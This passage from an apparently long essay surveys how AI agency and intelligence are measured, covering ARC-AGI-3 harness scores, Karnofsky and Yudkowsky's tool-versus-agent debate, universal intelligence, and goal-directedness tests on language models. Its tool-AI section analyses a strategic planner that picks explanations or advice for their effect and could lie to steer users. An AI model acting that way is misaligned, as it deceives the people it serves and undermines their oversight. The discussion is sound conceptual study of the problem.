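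It is therefore important to hold the harness fixed when comparing models, and vice versa. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Switching from Sol to Astra on that harness therefore raised the score by about 55 points, and changing Astra's harness raised it by about 37 more.

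The Standard harness gives the fairer score for comparing Astra with models from other companies, though it may put a model at a disadvantage if its developers trained it to rely on retained reasoning. The adapter score better shows what Astra can do in a product that has the adapter's features. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule that interfaces should neither add nor hide information about the task gives some support to the adapter, which returns the model's own earlier reasoning and, as ARC Prize describes it, adds nothing about the games.

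Other harnesses might not pass that test. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, report a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their harness, compared with its official 30.16%. They probably used the public games, since ARC Prize does not release the others for general use, and anyone can study the public games while building a harness. Success on those games may not carry over to the others. One contestant in ARC Prize's competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results (ARC Prize, 2026). The Strands score might reflect better memory, prior knowledge of the games or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

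### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning than a set of fixed puzzles, because an agent has to find out what the goal is before it can pursue it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities the test requires. But its 135 games are a much narrower sample than "a wide range of environments" suggests. People designed all of them, and all take place on a coloured grid. Success there is little evidence of ability in conversation, physical work or projects that last for months.

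The designers also wanted games that were "easy for humans, hard for AI". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in AI systems, but some of the gap at launch came from how the games were chosen. Λone may have had the opposite bias, since its small, repetitive environments suited a program that keeps a table of rewards. Neither result shows how people and machines would compare on an unbiased sample of tasks.

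The score counts only actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time before each move without penalty. Astra's Standard runs cost about $470 a game. This scoring fits Chollet's main definition, which leaves out computing power, but not Wang's, which limits it.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter, since the Standard score is too low for that. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room to measure improvement. ARC Prize still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That caution is reasonable, because a near-perfect score shows that a system can learn this kind of game efficiently, but the benchmark has no other kind of task to test whether the ability extends further.

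### Predicting success from a task's demands

A single percentage gives little idea of how a system will do on a task outside the test. In 2025, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others proposed ability scales, which rate how much a task demands of different abilities and use those ratings to predict whether a system will succeed. This extends an earlier method by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which plotted success against a single scale of difficulty.

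Suppose a system usually succeeds on tasks up to level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in specialist knowledge. It should succeed on a task that requires level 3 reasoning and level 1 knowledge, but fail one that requires level 3 reasoning and level 5 knowledge. A total score would hide the difference between its reasoning and its knowledge, and two systems with the same total could fail for opposite reasons, one because it lacks knowledge and the other because it reasons poorly.

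The approach makes the choice of environments less important in one respect, because the tasks have to cover the full range of each scale but don't have to be a representative sample of every possible task. But someone still has to choose the scales and rate the tasks, and a prediction can fail if a task depends on an ability that none of the scales measures. The profile also describes only the system that was tested, so if the developers give the same model a better memory, they need to measure it again.

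## Can the measures tell a general agent from a complex tool?

Scores on tests like ARC-AGI-3 show how well a system does once someone has connected its outputs to a game, but not whether the system is an agent in its own right or a complicated tool that somebody is using to play.

### Reporting an action or carrying it out

In Karnofsky's 2012 essay, a tool reports which action $A$ would maximise some parameter $P$, while an agent carries $A$ out. In the excerpt in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the tool also reports what $A$ would probably lead to and which other actions would give a high $P$.

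Karnofsky argued that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. He considered it a category error to say that a tool "wants" anything, because its instructions don't include maximising $P$. For the same reason, he did not expect a tool to deceive its user. If it needed more data, it could explain why and let the user decide.

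Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the two kinds of program would look much more alike inside than outside. Both need a model of the world and of what the user wants, and a way to find good plans without checking every possible one. Reporting a plan is also difficult. Deep Blue's full reason for a move, for example, is a search tree with billions of branches, so the program has to select what to show. If it selects explanations for their effect on the user, it might give a false one that leads the user to do what it rates as best. Yudkowsky also doubted that most software waits for approval, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without it.

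A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that the shared calculation doesn't specify whether the program predicts what will happen if people carry out $A$ or what will happen if it outputs $A$. These predictions can differ when people do not always follow advice.

Suppose plan X is worth 1 if the user carries it out, plan Y is worth 0.8, and a plan the user ignores is worth 0. The user finds X strange and would follow it only half the time, but would follow Y 90% of the time. A candid planner scores each plan as if the user will carry it out, so it prints X, which has an expected value of 0.5. A strategic planner scores the effect of printing each plan, so it prints Y, which has an expected value of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

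The strategic planner only prints, but it chooses its words for their consequences, just as an agent chooses its actions. That helps the user in this example, but the same calculation would produce a lie whenever a lie led to a higher $P$. Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to deceive therefore applies only to a candid planner.

### What universal intelligence can separate

Legg and Hutter's measure, $\Upsilon$, scores only policies, so the printing planner and the acting planner get the same score if they produce the same symbol after every history. They differ in what the symbol is connected to, and the formula treats that connection as part of the environment. It sums over environments where the symbol operates a switch and others where it appears on a screen in front of a person.

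A tester could insist on counting only what happens to the switch. The printing planner would then need a user to complete the connection, and the tester would be scoring the two together. Suppose its advice is always right, a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The user follows the advice with probability $q$ and otherwise flips a coin:

$$V = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

The pair earns 1 if the user always follows the advice, 0.75 if the user follows it half the time, and 0.5 if the user never does. The planner is equally good in all three cases.

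$\Upsilon$ can distinguish the candid planner from the strategic one because they print different outputs. In the example with plans X and Y, the strategic planner scores higher. AIXI connected only to a monitor would also be strategic, since it chooses every output for its effect on future reward. A developer who used $\Upsilon$ to select a tool would therefore be selecting for the behaviour that Karnofsky hoped tools would lack.

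A look-up table that copies a planner also shares its policy, and therefore its score.

$\Upsilon$ is worse at measuring a capable system that has a goal of its own. Such a system might be able to work out how any panel of switches is wired but use this ability only to keep a lamp lit, whatever the reward. If it succeeds 90% of the time, it earns 0.9 in an environment that rewards a lit lamp and 0.1 in an equally weighted environment that rewards a dark one, an average of 0.5. A system that flipped the switches at random would earn the same average if it left the lamp lit half the time.

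Alexander and Hutter's theorem implies that the system would score 0 on a symmetric reference machine, as a thermostat does. If engineers made the lamp-keeper pursue reward without changing its other abilities, its average in the two environments would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

Legg and Hutter could reply that a system that will not work for reward does lack the ability to achieve the goals they are testing. That fits their definition, but it makes a low score hard to interpret, just as a blank intelligence test could come from a child who was bored or from one who could not do it.

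A participant in a forum discussion about defining intelligence proposed another awkward case, a magic wand that turns everything it touches into gold. The wand has a lot of optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense. If each of ten objects in a room would otherwise have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being gold, turning all ten into gold takes about 100 bits of optimization. The participant concluded that optimization cannot be the same as intelligence. Someone else replied that the wand lacks generality because it can only make gold, and the participant answered that an AI devoted to making paperclips is just as limited.

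$\Upsilon$ gives the right result for the wand. With balanced weights, the wand scores no better than chance, and the magic in its body does not raise its score.

But the paperclip maker would also score at chance if it ignored reward, even if it could learn chess, write software and negotiate contracts whenever that brought more paperclips. Like the wand, it has a single goal, but it can pursue that goal in many ways, while the wand has only one. $\Upsilon$ tests a system by varying the goal, so it does not detect a system that is flexible only in how it pursues its goal.

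A high score on a balanced machine is therefore good evidence that a system is general and behaves as though reward were its goal. A low score could mean that the system is narrow, learns slowly, has a bad interface or is pursuing something else. No score shows whether the system has a goal of its own, because in Legg and Hutter's framework the goal always comes from the environment.

### The measures side by side

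The table compares six approaches on the systems discussed so far. A dagger marks a result that a published work states for that system or proves for a class that includes it. The other entries are inferences from the definitions. The acting planner is general and learns how its actions turn out, and the printing planner is candid.

| System | Universal intelligence | Generality metric | Agent or device | Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | Intervention test | Organisational account |
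|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Chance† | Can be high, with low capability | Borderline† | High | Not an agent† | Not an agent |
| Plant with fixed responses | Chance† | Can be high, with low capability | Depends on the goals considered | High for reaching light | Not an agent | Good candidate |
| Chess program | Very low† | Low | Agent | High for winning | Not an agent | Not an agent |
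| Acting planner | High | High | Agent | High | Agent | Not an agent |
| Look-up table copying it | Same as planner† | Same as planner | Same as planner | Same as planner | Same, if its rows cover the change | Not an agent |
| Printing planner | Same as acting planner if connected the same way | Same as acting planner if connected the same way | Agent | High, but 0 if its advice has no effect† | Not an agent | Not an agent |
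| Lamp-keeper | Chance† | Low | Agent | High for the lamp | Agent | Not an agent |
| Gold wand | Chance† | Low | Device | 0 | Not an agent | Not an agent |

"Chance" in the universal intelligence column assumes a symmetric reference machine. The intervention test's negative results for the thermostat, plant and chess program exclude the designers or the evolution that produced these systems.

The generality metric has to be read alongside capability to make sense of simple systems. Suppose a thermostat solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 1 and nothing harder. Its capability is 0.5 and its generality is 2, ten times the generality of a system that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. The thermostat looks more general only because it stops succeeding at a lower difficulty. A chess program that solves one task in a hundred at every difficulty up to 100 has a capability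 of 1 and a generality of only about 0.1.

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness can separate the two planners, but it draws the line in an odd place, between no influence and very slight influence. Suppose the printing planner always gives the right yes-or-no recommendation. If the user ignores it completely, the planner cannot affect the outcome and scores 0. If the user heeds one recommendation in a thousand and otherwise flips a coin, the planner scores the full 1 bit per recommendation. The score reflects how well the goal predicts the system's choices, not how much those choices matter, and the planner's recommendations are exactly what we would predict from a system trying to use its tiny influence.

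The intervention test does better on this pair. Suppose a route planner's user stops following its directions but keeps supplying traffic data. A candid planner will still recommend a different route when a road closes, even though nobody will drive it. Its advice changes with the traffic but isn't chosen for its effects, so the test finds no decision. A strategic planner's recommendations would depend on what the user does with them, so the test would class it as an agent. The test would also class a planner as an agent if it steers the car itself and adapts when the steering changes.

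The organisational account can explain why a plant might have goals of its own, but it gives the same answer for every machine in the table, so it does not help to tell a planner from a wand.

No column identifies only general agents. A tester could get closer by using interventions to find out what a system is pursuing, then testing how well it achieves that goal across many environments. The lamp-keeper would then score 0.9 for keeping the lamp lit. The tester would still need a safeguard, such as the one in Kosoy's measure, against contrived goals.

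### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Several entries in the table change with what the tester includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, with adaptation as a separate fourth, and argue that each condition depends on an independent choice.

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. In a learning program, the boundary might enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can change accordingly.
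- **Source of action.** In a causal diagram like Kenton and colleagues', one choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all. An observer therefore needs some principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
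- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which could count as adapting. It also gives the same output whenever the same input returns, which could count as not adapting.

Abel and colleagues call this set of four choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to one. They argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof to future work.

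They make a good case that a tester has to choose a frame, but this doesn't show that the answer changes with every choice. Their claims about the four conditions are limited to "nearly all" systems, "many" systems, or the existence of certain cases. For example, an observer who draws the boundary around the clockwork toy that always steps right will find that it doesn't adapt, whether they change the cheese odds or the ice.

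Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the purpose of an investigation often settles them. For example, someone who wants to know whether a robot can still find the door with its camera unplugged should put the camera outside the boundary.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever of two routes it takes, so walking at random is as good a way to reach the black hole as any other. Whether the mouse can "affect" the outcome depends on whether the observer treats the two routes as one outcome or as different outcomes of equal value.

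They add a practical difficulty with a second mouse. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects it to do. The calculation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious problem for testers, but there can still be a right answer. The result of perfect play in chess would also take hopelessly long to calculate, but it is the same whoever calculates it.

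Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not easily settle the question, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly.

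The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Sorting data points is a poor substitute for pursuing a goal, and many different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. A tester could probably have identified each network's task by giving it examples from both tasks and seeing which it sorted correctly. The experiment shows that a network's task can be hard to read from its raw weights, but it doesn't show that the task couldn't be identified at all.

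A more general reply to both papers is that a measure can be relative and still be exact. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are matters of fact. Orseau and colleagues called their comparison of agents and devices "a relative definition of agency" in their subtitle, but two testers who agree on the possible goals, device rules and weights will calculate the same probability that a system is an agent.

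Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one speed measurement into the other, but no similar rule converts a probability of agency based on four possible goals into one based on forty. Two testers can therefore each get an exact measure of agency and still find their results hard to compare.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They insist that the results describe the relation between a system and a modelling framework, not an underlying property of the system. But although the framework determines which goals the tester considers, the system determines which of those goals still predict its behaviour when the tester moves the cheese or blocks a corridor.

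### How far language models use their abilities

The lamp-keeper scored badly because it did not use its abilities for the goal it was given, and a performance score cannot distinguish this from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as follows:

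$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. A system that does no better than random scores 0.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine measurements is off by about 0.3 cm. A separate task tests how accurately the model can estimate the height of one block when that is all it has to do.

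Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. The three possible towers are 14, 15 and 17 cm, so choosing at random gives an average of 15.3 cm. If the model's accuracy in the separate task would let it average 16.8 cm, but its towers actually average 16.2 cm, its score is:

$$\frac{16.2 - 15.3}{16.8 - 15.3} = 0.6$$

These figures are invented, but Everitt and colleagues made the same kind of comparison. They used 10,000 simulations for each task and setting to estimate what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities.

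In their other three tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, it knew the heights and only had to name the best division. In another, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would turn into a random one and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt it. In the last, it had to measure the blocks as well. Separate tests covered each skill the tasks required, such as thinking of possible divisions and calculating the towers' heights.

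Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that required measuring was too small to be certain. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

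All eight models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. The method will stay useful longer, but it can miss unused ability because the separate tasks show what a model does when asked for one thing, which may not be the most it can do. For example, a model that took a single careless measurement in both settings would appear to be using its abilities fully. A shortfall might also come from difficulty in combining skills, which is arguably a lack of ability rather than effort.

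Everitt and colleagues compared their measure with two tests of persistence. In one, a tower of 15 blocks falls down during construction and the model can rebuild it or give up. The other counts how many measurements a model takes when each extra one helps less than the last. They found their measure consistent with both tests. But persistence alone does not show that a system is determined, because, as they warned, a language model may keep measuring because it is stuck in a loop of repeating itself.

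*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether a goal still explains a language model agent's behaviour when the situation changes. The agent was not disrupted by changes that kept the task equally difficult, or by goals that were only a means to something else. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals did influence it. A performance score from a world without such cues would not have shown this influence.

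These experiments measure how reliably a model pursues a goal that someone gives it, which a good tool should also do. A model with a perfect score could be an agent with the goal of helping its user, or it could have no goal until a prompt supplies one, and it would arrange the blocks the same way in either case.

### Model, harness and user

Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries matters for language models because there are at least three places to draw the boundary. Suppose someone asks an AI system to book a train ticket. The model produces text, and a harness turns some of that text into searches and purchases and returns the results.

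| What is inside the boundary | What counts as an action | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Producing text | The prompt, outside the boundary |
| Model and harness | Searching and buying | The user, outside the boundary |
| Model, harness and user | Whatever the person and the software do | The user, inside the boundary |

The intervention test can give different answers for the model alone, the model with its harness, and the two together with the user. Suppose the booking site changes so that the "confirm" button cancels the order. A model that produces all its instructions at once, without feedback, cannot detect the change. If the harness returns the cancellation notice and lets the model try again, the two together may find another way to buy the ticket. If the harness hides the notice, only the user will see that no ticket has arrived and ask the system to try again.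 The ability to adapt belongs to whichever system includes both the feedback and the means to respond to it.

The harness can also switch a system between Karnofsky's two modes. The same model is a tool if the harness displays a proposed purchase and waits for approval, and an agent if the harness makes the purchase at once. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described the move from tool to agent as the natural course of automation. Administrators write a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, they let it act with as little human input as possible. Users who approve every purchase without reading it have made much the same change, even though the harness still waits for their approval.

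Companies define "agent" differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises independence from the user. They also quote Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", so the emphasis is on whether the model controls the process. Suppose a fixed script asks a model to summarise each new email and then files the summary. The script and model arguably meet OpenAI's definition, because they accomplish the task independently, but they do not meet Anthropic's, because the script decides every step.

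Lassiter and Bent survey ways to measure five dimensions of "agenticness": interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. A profile across these dimensions is more informative than a single yes-or-no label. But many of the available tests measure success at an assigned task. One navigation score, for example, gives 0.5 to a robot that walks 20 metres to a target when the shortest route is 10 metres. The score measures how efficiently the robot reached the target but does not indicate who chose the target.

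Who chooses the goal is central to Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*. Krakauer models people and tools as the same kind of system, with memory, operations and a policy that includes the choice of goal. The agent is whichever of them holds the policy and sets the goal. This definition disagrees with Karnofsky's when one party chooses the goal and the other carries out the plan:

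| Who sets the goal | Who carries out the plan | AI system on Karnofsky's definition | AI system on Krakauer's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | Tool | Tool |
| User | AI system | Agent | Tool |
| AI system | User | Tool | Agent |
| AI system | AI system | Agent | Agent |

An AI system that buys the ticket its user asked for is an agent on Karnofsky's definition and a tool on Krakauer's. If someone asks a chatbot what to do with their life and follows the answer, the chatbot is a tool on Karnofsky's definition, because the person carries out every step, and an agent on Krakauer's, because the chatbot has set the goal.

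Krakauer argues that a person and a tool can switch roles without anyone intending it. This happens when the person is unsure which goal to pursue, and the tool is at least as good as the person at memory and operations and better at choosing a policy. Handing the policy to the tool is then the fastest way to reach the goal, and the person becomes the tool's instrument. To take the policy back, the person would have to learn the tool's model, which Krakauer concludes is impractical when the model is far too large for anyone to absorb.

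The argument rests on a related model of skill, in which people lose competence at work they hand over to a tool and then rely on the tool even more. In his simulations, a person with no prior skill becomes dependent once the tool's availability passes about 38% of the model's scale, while a well-trained person becomes dependent only at about 87%. Making the tool less available does not restore the skill until availability falls well below the threshold at which the person became dependent. The thresholds depend on the model's settings, so they are not predictions about any particular product.

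The evidence that people lose skills is much better than the evidence that they lose control of their goals. Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which skills declined with disuse, along with research on satellite navigation and pilots. None of this shows people letting a tool choose their goals. The model also treats an uncertain goal as something in the environment that a better predictor can discover. That fits a doctor looking for the right treatment better than someone deciding what they value, because in the second case there may be no answer for the tool to predict.

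Even so, a tester could study the choice of goal directly. They could record which goals a person names before using a system, which ones the system proposes, and which ones the person later pursues. They could then withdraw the system or change its proposals and see whether the person's goals change too. $\Upsilon$ cannot measure this influence because it assigns the goal before the interaction begins.
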